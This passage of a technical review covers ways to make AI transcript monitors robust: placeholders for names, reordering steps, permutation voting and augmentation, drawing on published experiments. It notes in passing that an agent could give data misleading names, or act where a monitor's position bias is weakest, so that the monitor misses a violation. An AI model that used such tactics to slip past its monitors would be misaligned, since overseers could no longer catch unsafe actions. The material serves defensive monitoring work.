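| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |

These models scored 5 to 9 points lower with placeholders, and nearly all the new errors were rejections of correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5 percent of the correct descriptions with the original names but only 59.5 percent with placeholders. It rejected every wrong description in both cases. A monitor could drift towards one verdict in the same way, but we can't tell from this experiment whether that verdict would be "safe" or "unsafe". An operator who introduces placeholders should therefore recalibrate the threshold on transcripts in canonical form.

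The models could still pick the correct description when the alternative came from another function. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0 percent of the time with either original names or placeholders. Llama 3's accuracy didn't change either, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's fell by less than half a percentage point. This choice is easier than a yes-or-no verdict because the wrong description had nothing to do with the code. Still, the result suggests that placeholders can shift a model's verdicts without much harming its ability to compare descriptions. Weng's team found a similar pattern when they reworded a judge's policy.

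### Separating lost information from unfamiliar text

Neutral placeholders are both less informative and less familiar than ordinary names, so we can't separate the two effects using accuracy alone. A cleaner test changes a name that the model doesn't need. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code, for example because the code set the variable to a number. For each variable, they changed only its name and asked the model for its type.

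| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Placeholder | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

None of the differences from the results with the original names was statistically significant. One unfamiliar label did little harm when the rest of the text was enough to determine the answer.

TF-Bench also tests type inference, but the models in the table above lost 29 to 47 points there. Shen's team changed one name and left everything else readable, including the names of built-in types, and the models only had to pick one of 15 labels. TF-Bench replaced every name and required a full signature. The effect of a single placeholder in a readable transcript therefore poorly predicts the effect of a normalizer that replaces every user, path and tool.

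He and colleagues also tested each kind of renaming separately on three of the strongest models of the time. Changing the letters that stand for arbitrary types, for example from *a* to *t1*, had a much smaller effect than changing the names of types or functions. Those letters have no descriptive meaning, so the result suggests that the drop came mainly from losing meaning or cues to a memorized answer. But *t1* is only slightly less ordinary than *a*, so this is a weak test of whether unfamiliar text causes the drop.

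The comparison between neutral and random names in CLARC looks like a better test, because neither kind describes what the code does. Random names usually gave worse results. For functions with custom types, the search model Nomic-emb-code ranked the correct function first 54.8 percent of the time with neutral names and 34.8 percent with random ones. However, neutral names such as func_a and var_b still show whether something is a function or a variable, which random names don't. CLARC suggests that these hints explain the difference. If so, the result is further evidence of lost information, and a reason to prefer labels such as FILE_1 and USER_1 to random codes.

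A large change in the form of the text can lower search accuracy by itself. CLARC also compiled the functions into assembly, a low-level language close to a processor's own instructions. For the simplest functions, Voyage's model ranked the correct one first in 72.7 percent of searches with random names but in only 19.9 percent after compilation. The original names were missing in both cases, so their loss can't explain the further drop. Compilation also made these functions about six times longer and broke their logic into small steps. A normalizer that replaces names but keeps the transcript's layout avoids most of this problem.

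The opposite experiment changes the names but keeps their meaning. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 25 programming tasks from two Java projects. For each task, a language model chose plausible new names with similar meanings for about 900 classes, methods and variables, and a tool updated every mention, including those in the task description and the tests. Each agent attempted each version ten times, and its score was the percentage of tests that passed.

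Renaming had no detectable effect on success. The average score rose by 2.6 points for Claude Code and fell by 0.3 for Codex. Most of this change came from the few runs whose code didn't compile. Among the runs that compiled, Claude Code's average went from 93.56 to 93.58 and Codex's from 94.12 to 93.83.

Random variation was larger than any of these changes. Across repeated runs of the same version of a task, scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Drăgoi therefore also tested whether the scores could be shown to be within 2.5 points of the original. They could for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and the remaining tasks were inconclusive. Tests of a monitor also need repeated runs, because random variation can hide a small effect or look like one.

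When similar names replaced the original ones, the models Shen's team tested lost 2 to 7 points of accuracy in the matching task and 3 to 12 points when completing a partly written function. Some of the replacements may have been poor synonyms, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. All four models completed functions better with neutral placeholders than with similar names. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, solved 83.9 percent with placeholders and 76.4 percent with similar names. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym can bring in wrong associations that a neutral label avoids.

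Agents also have an advantage over models that answer in one step, because they can open more files, run the tests and correct their mistakes. Both of Drăgoi's agents appeared to read about 15 percent more lines of code when the tasks also had restructured code and reordered methods, although the evidence for this was weak. A monitor usually has only the transcript, so it can't recover in the same way.

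The location of the information also matters. In another experiment, Shen's team added a line that assigned an outside function to a placeholder, then used the placeholder everywhere else. The original name was still in the text, but not where the code used the function. Accuracy in the matching task was 2 to 4 points lower than for code with a similar but useless addition. A monitor may likewise make less use of a table of placeholders at the top of a transcript than of a description beside each mention. Writing "delete DIR_2 (payroll logs)" takes more space than "delete DIR_2", but the monitor doesn't have to look up the description.

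### Names that mislead

Replacing misleading names with placeholders can also improve a model's accuracy. In the matching test, all the models did better with placeholders than with misleading names, by 12 to 17 points for the three in the table. When those three had to choose between the correct description and that of the function the misleading names came from, they were right only 73 to 79 percent of the time. They had scored nearly 99 percent with placeholders, so the misleading names must have led them to choose the wrong description.

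In one case, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the start of a function to compute the mean absolute deviation of a list, the average distance of its numbers from their mean. The model completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the researchers renamed the function even_odd_count and its first variable even_count, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the code it was given had just computed an average.

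Misleading names can also steer coding agents. This matters for monitoring because the agent often chooses the names itself. If an agent stores the payroll logs in a folder called old_billing_copies, a monitor may rely on the name and overlook how the files got there. Replacing the name with a placeholder removes the false suggestion, provided the placeholder's description comes from the file's history and not from the name.

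Warning a model about altered names is less reliable than changing the text itself. Shen's team told models that names might have been altered and asked them to substitute neutral ones before answering. They also tried adding examples with altered names. These prompts improved several scores, but none removed the difference in scores between original and misleading names.

When the researchers replaced a single name in each function, the resulting summaries overlapped least with the correct ones if it was the function's own name. The average overlap score was 16.8 for function names, 18.5 for parameters and 19.0 for local variables, although a function's name appeared only about once in the code and the others two or three times. The three kinds of name also appear in different places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their meaning. But a tool's name in a transcript plays a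 similar role to a function's name, which is a reason to map fs.read to the readable read_file rather than to TOOL_1.

### Models trained on normalized code

Most of the losses described so far come from models that were not trained on renamed code. Normalization can help when it is applied to both the training data and the test data. RealVul, the vulnerability detector built by Cao and colleagues, standardizes variable names but not function names, and removes long text strings unrelated to security. The researchers trained and tested five models, with and without these changes, on detecting a flaw that lets attackers insert their own code into a web page.

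Normalization improved the F1 score in most cases, with differences of up to 14 points. The exception was StarCoder2-3b, which did worse with normalized code when tested on projects it had not seen in training. The experiment changed names and text strings together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the names. It also doesn't support hiding everything. The researchers think standardizing function names might help further, but only if another analysis first recorded what each function did.

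In an early example of robustness by construction, Wang and colleagues trained models to identify a program's author from normalized code and ran every new program through the same normalizer before classifying it. An attacker's changes could therefore affect the prediction only if they survived normalization. Against attacks that searched for a disguise, this raised accuracy by up to 70 percent over undefended models. It also did about 45 percent better than adversarial training, in which the model learns from disguised examples, and preparing the models took less than 12 hours instead of more than 20 days.

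The study also proves that if an attacker can reverse every change, the best classifier that uses normalized inputs is as accurate under attack as the best one that adversarial training could produce. Consistent renaming is reversible in this sense. However, the theorem compares ideal classifiers, and an existing monitor that an operator merely prompts may be far from ideal.

RealVul and the authorship models suggest that a monitor trained on canonical transcripts would lose less accuracy than one trained without placeholders. They don't prove it, because the only names RealVul hid were mostly irrelevant to its task, and the authorship study didn't change variable or function names.

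### Masked fields in system logs

Software that looks for faults in system logs has masked variable text for many years. A log parser reduces each message to a template, in which wildcards replace the variable words. A detector then looks for unusual patterns in the sequence of templates. New addresses and durations don't affect it, just as new user names don't affect a monitor that sees USER_1 in their place.

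The parser has to guess which words are variable, and it can mask the word that marks a fault. *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (Le and Zhang, 2021) describes cases where this happened. Suppose a log contains "Backup check: passed" and "Backup check: failed". Only the last word differs, so a parser may reduce both messages to the template "Backup check: *". A detector that reads only the templates then cannot find the failure.

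*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Khan et al., 2024) found no strong correlation between the accuracy of log parsers and the accuracy of the anomaly detectors that use their output.

| | Parser A | Parser B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a wrong template | 200 | 5 |
| What goes wrong | Routine messages of one kind get two different templates | Five failed backup checks get the same template as successful ones |
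| Parser accuracy | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| Can a detector still find the failures? | Yes | No |

Parser accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a detector needs the parser to preserve the differences between normal and faulty behaviour. Khan's team call this distinguishability. In the notation for canonical forms, *c* preserves the distinction if *c(x) ≠ c(y)* whenever *x* is a normal log and *y* is a faulty one. A parser can make many mistakes and still meet this condition.

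Distinguishability applies directly to transcripts if we replace "normal" and "faulty" with "safe" and "unsafe". A normalizer that writes PATH for every path fails this test. But distinguishability isn't enough by itself. Leaving every transcript unchanged would preserve all the differences, including those between Ana's names and Raj's. An engineer should therefore measure two rates:

- the share of equivalent pairs that reach the same canonical text, which measures stability;
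- the share of safe–unsafe pairs that reach different canonical texts, which measures how much evidence remains.

Suppose one normalizer scores 99 percent on stability and 80 percent on evidence, and another scores 94 and 99 percent. The first will produce fewer flips, but it deletes the evidence for a fifth of the violations in the test set, so no monitor that reads its output can detect them. The second is usually the better choice, because permutation voting or training may reduce the remaining flips but can't restore deleted evidence.

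A monitor can also miss a difference that the canonical text preserves. The preserved differences set only an upper limit on what the monitor can detect, so an operator still has to run it to find out what it does detect.

Some log detectors from 2025 and 2026 keep the raw parameters. This preserves informative values but also brings back the variation that templates were meant to remove. Typed placeholders are a compromise between keeping parameters and discarding them.

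### What to expect from a transcript monitor

Judging by these results, replacing Ana's user name with USER_1 in her transcript should do little harm, because the transcript would still show the request, who owns the files and the order of the steps. Replacing every directory with a bare number is riskier, because if the agent had worked on the payroll logs throughout, the transcript would no longer show it.

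An operator can measure both causes of a loss by scoring the same labelled transcripts in four versions. Here are some hypothetical results:

| Version of the transcripts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Original names | 92% |
| Other ordinary names with the same meaning | 91% |
| Placeholders with descriptions | 89% |
| Placeholders alone | 78% |

The last two versions contain the same artificial labels, so most of the 11-point difference between them reflects lost information. The one-point difference between the first two versions shows how much the monitor depends on particular names. The two-point difference between the second and third could come from unfamiliar labels or from details that the descriptions leave out. In this case, the operator should keep the descriptions and need not worry much about how the labels look.

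The experiments with code are an imperfect guide to transcripts, because bare placeholders could remove more information from a transcript than from a program. A program contains the instructions that determine what it does, so a careful reader can understand it without the names of local variables. In a transcript, the name /var/log/payroll/ may be the only evidence that the directory holds salary records, so hiding it can remove a fact that the reader cannot recover by reasoning.

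Monitors could also be less affected by renaming than models in code experiments. The user's request and the agent's comments often explain in plain language what the agent is doing, whereas researchers usually remove or restrict such explanations when they test models on code. Judging that "the agent deleted something it had not archived" may also require much less deduction than inferring a Haskell type signature.

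Most of these studies report average accuracy, which can hide inconsistent verdicts. If renaming turns 10 of 100 correct answers into errors and corrects 10 other answers, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts changed. So Drăgoi's stable averages don't show that each run would have ended the same way, and a monitor with unchanged accuracy might still have a high flip rate.

Average accuracy can also hide missed violations. If 1 percent of transcripts are unsafe and placeholders cause the monitor to miss half of those it used to catch, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, which is smaller than many of the random differences in these experiments. An operator should report the detection rate on unsafe transcripts separately and include enough of them to measure it. With 20 unsafe transcripts, a single changed verdict moves the rate by 5 percentage points.

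## Experiments that shuffle the order of a model's input

Reordering the steps of a transcript removes nothing from the individual steps, unlike replacing text with placeholders. A monitor's score can still change, because language models use information better at some positions in their input than at others. Researchers have measured this effect mainly with lists, multiple-choice questions and maths problems, where they can shuffle the input and still know the right answer.

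### Shuffling a list and combining the rankings

In 2023, Tang and colleagues tested their shuffling procedure, permutation self-consistency, on tasks in which a language model sorts a list. The method finds the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the rankings the model produces from the shuffled lists.

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they order differently. ABCD and BACD have a distance of 1, because only A and B are swapped. Suppose three shuffles produce the rankings BACD, ACBD and ABDC. The ranking ABCD has a distance of 1 from each, so its total is 3, while each of the three rankings has a total of 4. The method therefore returns ABCD, although the model never produced it. Each mistake occurs in only one of the three rankings, and the other two have that pair in the correct order.

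The researchers tried this on 100 lists for each of three tasks: sorting ten arithmetic expressions by value, putting ten words in alphabetical order, and restoring the order of the sentences in a maths problem. The score for a list of *n* items is *100 × (1 − 2d / C(n, 2))*, where *d* is the distance between the model's ranking and the correct one and *C(n, 2)* is the number of pairs. Scores range from −100 for a completely reversed ranking to 100 for a perfect one. Each cell in the table gives the median score of twenty single runs, followed by the score after combining them.

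| Model | Expressions | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.5 → 89.6 | 89.9 → 92.0 | 88.4 → 90.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 → 75.2 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 82.1 → 88.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 27.9 → 31.3 | 74.6 → 81.0 | 61.1 → 71.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 → 52.9 | 55.3 → 74.2 | 46.7 → 65.3 |

Ten expressions form 45 pairs, so GPT-4's improvement on the first task means it misplaced about 2.3 pairs per list instead of 3.7. The gains were generally smaller where the single runs were already good. Most of the improvement came from the first five shuffles, and shuffles beyond ten added little. Combining shuffling with more randomness in the model's choice of words did not help, and it worsened results on the sentence task.

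Tang's team also tested invariance more directly by having the models rank 20 passages from a keyword search by their relevance to a query. They presented the passages in the search engine's order and then in reverse. The scores below, from two standard test sets, measure the quality of the top ten results on a 100-point scale.

| Model and test set | One run, original order | One run, reversed | Twenty shuffles, original order | Twenty shuffles, reversed |
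|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2019 | 61.0 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-3.5, 2020 | 57.6 | 52.7 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4, 2019 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4, 2020 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |

Reversing the list lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 5 points in a single run and raised GPT-4's by 2 to 3 points. With twenty shuffles, the difference between the two starting orders was at most 1.4 points. That difference probably comes from chance in the shuffling, which a monitor's operator can remove by seeding the shuffles from the canonical form.

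The researchers used the same data to find where in the list each model was least consistent. They counted how often a model's ranking reversed the input order of two passages. Because the input order was random, a pair's position should have made no difference. But GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than pairs at either end, and GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start. An operator who has measured a monitor's position bias therefore needs to measure it again after switching the monitor to another model.

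### Four orders or all twenty-four

Multiple-choice questions are closer to monitoring than rankings are, because the model returns one answer. With four options, full permutation takes a majority vote over all 24 orders, while cyclic permutation uses only the four rotations.

*Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on six models that answer questions about audio recordings. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over four test sets.

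| Model | One pass | Cyclic, 4 passes | Full, 24 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 68.9 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 62.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 61.1 | 63.1 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 60.5 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 50.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 50.2 | 54.3 | 56.4 |

Cyclic permutation raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points with four passes, about two-thirds of the 4.2 points that full permutation gained with 24. Full permutation was more accurate in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. We can't tell how much of its lead comes from covering every order and how much from having more votes. A comparison with four randomly drawn orders would help separate the two effects.

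The models also had different position biases. When Lin and colleagues moved every correct answer to the same position, the accuracy of Gemini-2.0-Flash varied by about 5 percent and that of Phi-4-Multimodal by up to 24 percent. Phi-4-Multimodal tended to choose option A and avoid D, while Gemini tended to choose D. Voxtral-Mini avoided D in written questions but favoured it in spoken ones, so a model's bias can depend on the form of the input.

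Cyclic permutation doesn't guarantee invariance to the order in which the options arrive. If they arrive as A, B, C, D, the model sees only the four rotations of that order. If they arrive as A, B, D, C, it sees four different orders, so the two votes can have different winners. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out this weakness in *Set-LLM*. Sorting the options before rotating them would fix it, for the same reason that sorting fixes the average of a received order and its reverse.

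Egressy and Stühmer also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and tested it on every order of the options. Its average accuracy was 55.2 percent, but it answered only 23.7 percent of the questions correctly in every order. So for at least 31 percent of the questions, the order determined whether the answer was right, which the average alone does not show.

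A majority vote over all orders removed this dependence and raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 58.9 percent. On three other test sets, it changed the model's accuracy by −0.1 to +1.3 points. The larger Llama 3.1 8B gained less than half a point on two of these sets and lost slightly on the third. Voting made the answers consistent in all these cases, but an operator shouldn't count on it to make a monitor much more accurate.

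### Models without information about the order

A model can read the input once, without information about the order of certain marked parts, instead of reading it in many orders. This requires changes inside the model.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model gets information about their order in two ways. Positional encoding gives each token a number for its place in the text. The attention mask determines which other tokens the model can use when it processes a given token. Most language models can use only the earlier tokens, so the mask also provides information about order.

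McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both mechanisms in a method called Set-Based Prompting. The user marks parts of the prompt as parallel, such as the options of a question. The numbering of tokens then starts from the same number in every part. The mask lets the model use token *j* when it processes token *i* only if

- *j* has a position number no higher than that of *i*, and
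- the two tokens are in the same part, or at least one of them is outside all the parallel parts.

Attention sums contributions from the tokens that the mask allows, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Swapping two parts changes neither the position numbers nor the mask, so the output stays the same.

Set-LLM uses the same numbering inside the parts, but it also lets each token in the prompt attend to later ones. It still blocks attention between different members of a set.

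We can apply both methods to Ana's transcript by treating s1 as one part and the sequence s2, s3, s4 as another. Suppose the request has 20 tokens, s1 has 30 and the sequence has 100.

| Method | Request | s1 | s2 to s4 | s5 starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, s1 first | 1–20 | 21–50 | 51–150 | 151 |
| Set-Based Prompting | 1–20 | 21–50 | 21–120 | 121 |
| Set-LLM | 1–20 | 21–50 | 21–120 | 151 |

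The block on attention between parts lets Set-LLM distinguish which words belong to the same part. Suppose two parallel results read "billing archived" and "payroll missing". With shared position numbers but no block, Set-LLM could not distinguish them from "billing missing" and "payroll archived", because both pairs contain the same words at the same positions.

Egressy and Stühmer tested each change separately on ARC-Challenge, with Gemma 2B as the starting point:

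| Version | Average over all orders (%) | Correct in every order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| No position numbers, attention in both directions | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| The same, with shared numbering | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| The same, with attention blocked between options (Set-LLM) | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Set-LLM with extra training on about 10,000 general instructions | 65.0 | 65.0 |

With the extra training, Set-LLM also beat a majority vote over all the tested orders in 16 of 20 combinations of model and test set, using one pass instead of up to 24. The researchers had to retrain each model to work with the new mask and numbering. They used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each one separately for each test set. They also needed 32-bit arithmetic at test time, because at lower precision, adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

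Set-Based Prompting requires no training, but its accuracy is less reliable. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of all 24 orders of the answer options in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For Llama 2 models, it was in or above the middle half of the results for the separate orders. For Llama 3, it was about as low as with the worst order. The researchers suggest that the method reduces computation, withholds information from the parallel parts, and produces internal representations unlike those the model learned in training.

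In another of their experiments, the model had to find a fact in one of ten documents. Putting the documents into a few parallel groups worked better than making all ten parallel. The researchers think moderate grouping reduces position bias without making the input too unfamiliar.

Transcripts fit these methods poorly because many of their steps depend on one another. In the Ana example, s2, s3 and s4 must stay in one part so that the model can see that the agent verified the archive it had written. If all the steps form a single chain, none can be made parallel. Other transcripts have dependencies that parallel parts can't represent. Suppose an agent reads a rule, lists some logs, summarizes the rule, and archives the logs according to the rule. The summary depends only on the rule, but the archive depends on both the rule and the list. No arrangement of sequences and parallel parts, even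 with parts inside parts, allows exactly the admissible orders of these four steps.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest extending their method to a graph of tokens, which could handle such cases. The model could then process each step using the steps it depends on. But a monitor often needs to connect steps that don't depend on each other. An agent might read a list of passwords and separately look up an outside web address. Neither step depends on the other, but together they may be suspicious. If attention between them were blocked, the model could connect them only when it processed later text.

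This approach also requires access to the model's internal computation, which companies that offer a model only through an online service don't usually provide. Another problem is that numbers in the text can reintroduce the order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that numbering the options removes their guarantee, and placeholders numbered in the order received would do the same.

### Reordering compared with paraphrase

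Equivalent inputs can differ in wording as well as order. Zhang and Guo (2026) compared the two kinds of change in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* They edited maths questions and questions that require combining several facts, then counted how often an agent's final answer changed. They tested 68 cells, each a combination of a model, a set of questions and a way of running the agent. Some of these cells were repeats in which a different model wrote the edits.

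The researchers put paraphrases and synonyms in one group of edits, and reordering, formatting changes and irrelevant additions in another. After they matched the groups for how much text had changed, paraphrases and synonyms changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 cells. They then ran further checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Use three other measures of how much the text changed | Gap of 19.0 to 20.9 points |
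| Leave out the Qwen models | Gap falls to 11.1 points |
| Explain the gap by type of question and accuracy, allowing for the small number of models | No significant effect |
| Compare problems with one and several solution routes, within each set of questions | No significant difference in any of three sets |
| Have a model from another family write the edits | Ranking of eight cells by gap changes almost completely (correlation 0.14) |
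| Have a second model rejudge 1,486 decisions | Moderate agreement (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect); gap positive in 20 of 36 cells |
| Test a new model, Qwen2.5-14B | Gap of 1.1 points in the four cells where they expected one, and 0.4 in two others |

The gap does not depend on how edit size is measured, but its size depends heavily on which models are used. If the averages for all cells and for the non-Qwen cells are simple means, the remaining 20 cells must average a gap of about 40 points. A Qwen model also wrote most of the edits and judged the results, which may have inflated the gap. The new model's small gap is another reason not to expect a 20-point gap elsewhere.

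Even a reliable gap would not show that reordering is harmless. Zhang and Guo averaged the results of reordering with those of two other kinds of edit, so their headline figure doesn't isolate the effect of reordering. They also rearranged parts of a question before the agent started work, whereas a monitor's operator would rearrange steps in a finished transcript.

Other experiments found large effects from reordering alone. De Zarzà and colleagues gave seven models science problems with the independent facts in a different order. They scored each answer by its similarity to a reference solution, with a maximum score of 1. Reordering lowered the average score of DeepSeek-R1 by 0.17 and that of gpt-oss-20b by 0.27, while the Qwen3 models changed little. But the test had only 19 problems and ran each version once, at a setting that made answers vary between runs. Answers were also limited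 to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length.

*Lost in Reordering* (2026) gives stronger evidence, but for a different kind of reordering. It rearranged groups of words in Hindi versions of school maths problems, using five random seeds. Without a worked example in the prompt, the models' accuracy fell by 4 to 31 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B went from 84.0 to 73.6 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B from 56.6 to 25.4 percent. With one worked example, Llama lost only 8 points, mostly because its accuracy on the original questions fell to 38.7 percent, and partly because its accuracy on the reordered questions rose to 30.6 percent. We should expect smaller losses from reordering transcripts, because moving whole steps leaves the sentences within them readable.

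### Which findings carry over to transcripts

The experiments with lists probably overstate how much shuffling would improve a monitor's accuracy. A ranking of ten items contains 45 comparisons, and votes from other shuffles can correct each one separately. A monitor's verdict is a single decision, more like the answer to a multiple-choice question. In most tests on such questions, voting over all orders improved accuracy by no more than a few points. Most of the models in these experiments are small or several years old, so an operator should measure the effect on the model that will do the monitoring.

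Measuring position bias takes more care in a transcript than in a list, because only some steps can move. Lin's team could put the correct answer in any of the four positions. For s1, the operator can compare the monitor's scores across the step's four admissible places. The deletion must remain the last of the five steps, so it needs a different test. The operator could add an unrelated request from Ana, with its own harmless steps, before or after the original task. The right verdict would be the same, but the deletion would come near the end of the transcript if the request were added before the task, and near the middle if it were added after.

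| Place of the early deletion | Violations caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Near the end | 90 |
| Near the middle | 65 |

In this hypothetical result, the monitor misses 25 more violations when other work follows the deletion. Permutation voting couldn't fix this, because no admissible order moves a step past a user's message. The operator could instead have the monitor judge each request separately, with the earlier steps as background, so that the actions under review always come last.

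Differences in wording need a separate test. A normalizer can give two transcripts the same names and order of steps, but the agents' comments may still differ. One agent might write "The archive is complete" and another "I have confirmed that nothing is missing". If monitors react to paraphrase as strongly as some of Zhang and Guo's agents did, their verdicts could still flip after canonicalization and voting. The operator can measure this by paraphrasing the comments, leaving the tool calls and results unchanged, and comparing the excess flip rate with the rate for reordered steps.

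## Experiments that train models on relabelled and reordered examples

Augmentation can also cover differences in wording, which canonicalization and permutation voting do not remove. An engineer who can produce altered copies of a transcript can train a monitor on them, and the trained monitor still needs only one pass per verdict. It is less certain whether the monitor learns to ignore a whole kind of difference or only the particular edits in its training data.

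### How one labelled transcript becomes several examples

Ana's original transcript is labelled "safe". Combining ten user names with the four admissible orders turns it into 40 training examples, all with that label. The payroll variant yields another 40, all labelled "unsafe". The monitor therefore trains on examples whose labels depend on which directory was deleted and not on the user's name.

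Risse and Böhme (2023) formally state the condition for a valid copy in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Let *g(x)* be the correct label of an example *x*. An edit *t* preserves the labels of a dataset if *g(t(x)) = g(x)* for every example in it, and inverts them if *g(t(x)) ≠ g(x)* for every example. Whether an edit is valid therefore depends on the dataset. For example, changing Ana to Raj is valid only if no label in the dataset depends on a permission that only one of them has.

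A verdict carries over to every valid copy, but more detailed labels may need changes. If a label places the violation in the fifth step, the number has to change when that step moves. An explanation that mentions /home/ana/ has to use the new name if the directory is renamed. A label for "the first suspicious step" may not carry over at all, because reordering can change which suspicious step comes first. For example, if an agent reads a list of passwords and separately looks up an outside web address, either step can come first.

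The engineer should make the copies after dividing the transcripts into training and test sets. Otherwise a renamed copy of a training transcript can end up in the test set, where the monitor may recognize it. Copying also repeats labelling mistakes, so 40 copies of a mislabelled transcript give the monitor 40 wrong examples. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions that a widely used dataset labels as vulnerable, and found that 68 were, 23 weren't, and 9 remained unclear after ten minutes' work.

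### Penalizing disagreement between copies

Simply adding copies trains the monitor to be right on average. If *f(x)* is the monitor's score, *y* the label and *L* the loss on one example, training on *k* copies minimizes

*(1/k) Σ L(f(xᵢ), y)*.

A consistency penalty adds a second term, which compares the copies with one another:

*(1/k) Σ L(f(xᵢ), y) + λ × (the average of (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² over pairs of copies)*.

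Suppose two monitors score an unsafe transcript, whose ideal score is 1, and a renamed copy of it.

| | Score on the original | Score on the copy | Average squared error | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.058 |
| Monitor B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.75, only A's verdict flips. Training on copies alone treats the two monitors as equally good, while the penalty favours B. Because the penalty depends only on scores, the engineer can also apply it to unlabelled transcripts. But a monitor that gives every transcript the same score incurs no penalty, so the first term is still needed. Even with the penalty, training doesn't guarantee invariance on new transcripts, for the reasons that apply to augmentation in general.

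### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme tested how far augmentation generalizes. They used six models that predict whether a C or C++ function contains a security flaw, and wrote eleven edits that don't change the correct answer. Some rename the function or its parameters, reorder the parameters, or move the code into a separate function. Others add or remove comments, insert white space, or add code that never runs. The eleventh applies one of the other ten to each function at random.

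Their first algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original functions and test it on original functions.
2. Apply one edit to the test set and measure how much the score falls.
3. Apply the same edit to the training set, train a new model, and test it on the edited test set.
4. Test that new model on each of the other edits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every edit and average the results.

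The next table gives the results for Devign, a dataset of 26,400 functions from two open-source projects. The last three columns show the change, in percentage points, from the accuracy in the first column.

| Model | Accuracy without edits (%) | Edit in the test set only | Same edit in training | Different edit in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 |
| CoTexT | 67.3 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
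| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9 | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 |
| PLBart | 63.3 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 |

Training on the same edit used in the test recovered 69 percent of the lost accuracy on average, while training on a different edit made the loss about 30 percent larger. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, training on the same edit recovered 66 percent of the lost F1 score, and training on a different edit made the loss about 78 percent larger. Across both datasets, training on a different edit was worse than no augmentation in ten of the twelve cases and slightly better in the other two.

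The algorithm replaces the original functions in the training set with the edited ones, whereas an engineer would normally keep both. This makes the test harsher than ordinary augmentation. If every training function has an added comment, the model has no examples without one. Some of the extra loss may come from the missing originals.

Renaming the function or its parameters reduced performance by about one percentage point or less. Reordering the parameters reduced it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and adding a function that does nothing reduced it by 1.8 to 18.1. These models therefore depended more on layout than on names, so augmenting the training data only with new names would not have addressed the larger problem.

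Risse and Böhme then applied one of nine edits, chosen at random, to each training function and tested the models on the tenth. All six models did better than after training on a single different edit, but worse than after training on the test edit itself. Some of the gain over single-edit training may come from similarity between edits. For example, two of the ten edits insert comments, so when one is held out for testing, the other is still in the training set.

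Their second algorithm tests the opposite skill, changing the verdict when the right answer changes. They collected the repaired version of each vulnerable function in Devign and asked the models to tell the two apart. Average accuracy was 65.7 percent on the ordinary test set and 43.4 percent on the new one, where chance is 50 percent. Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions raised accuracy on such pairs to 59.8 percent, but these models reached only 55.9 percent on the ordinary test set. For a transcript monitor, the corresponding training pairs would be the original and payroll variants, which the engineer would need to mix with ordinary transcripts.

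All six models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained each one for a single task. A large language model that already handles many styles of text may transfer more of what it learns from one edit to another.

### Random tool names with the descriptions kept

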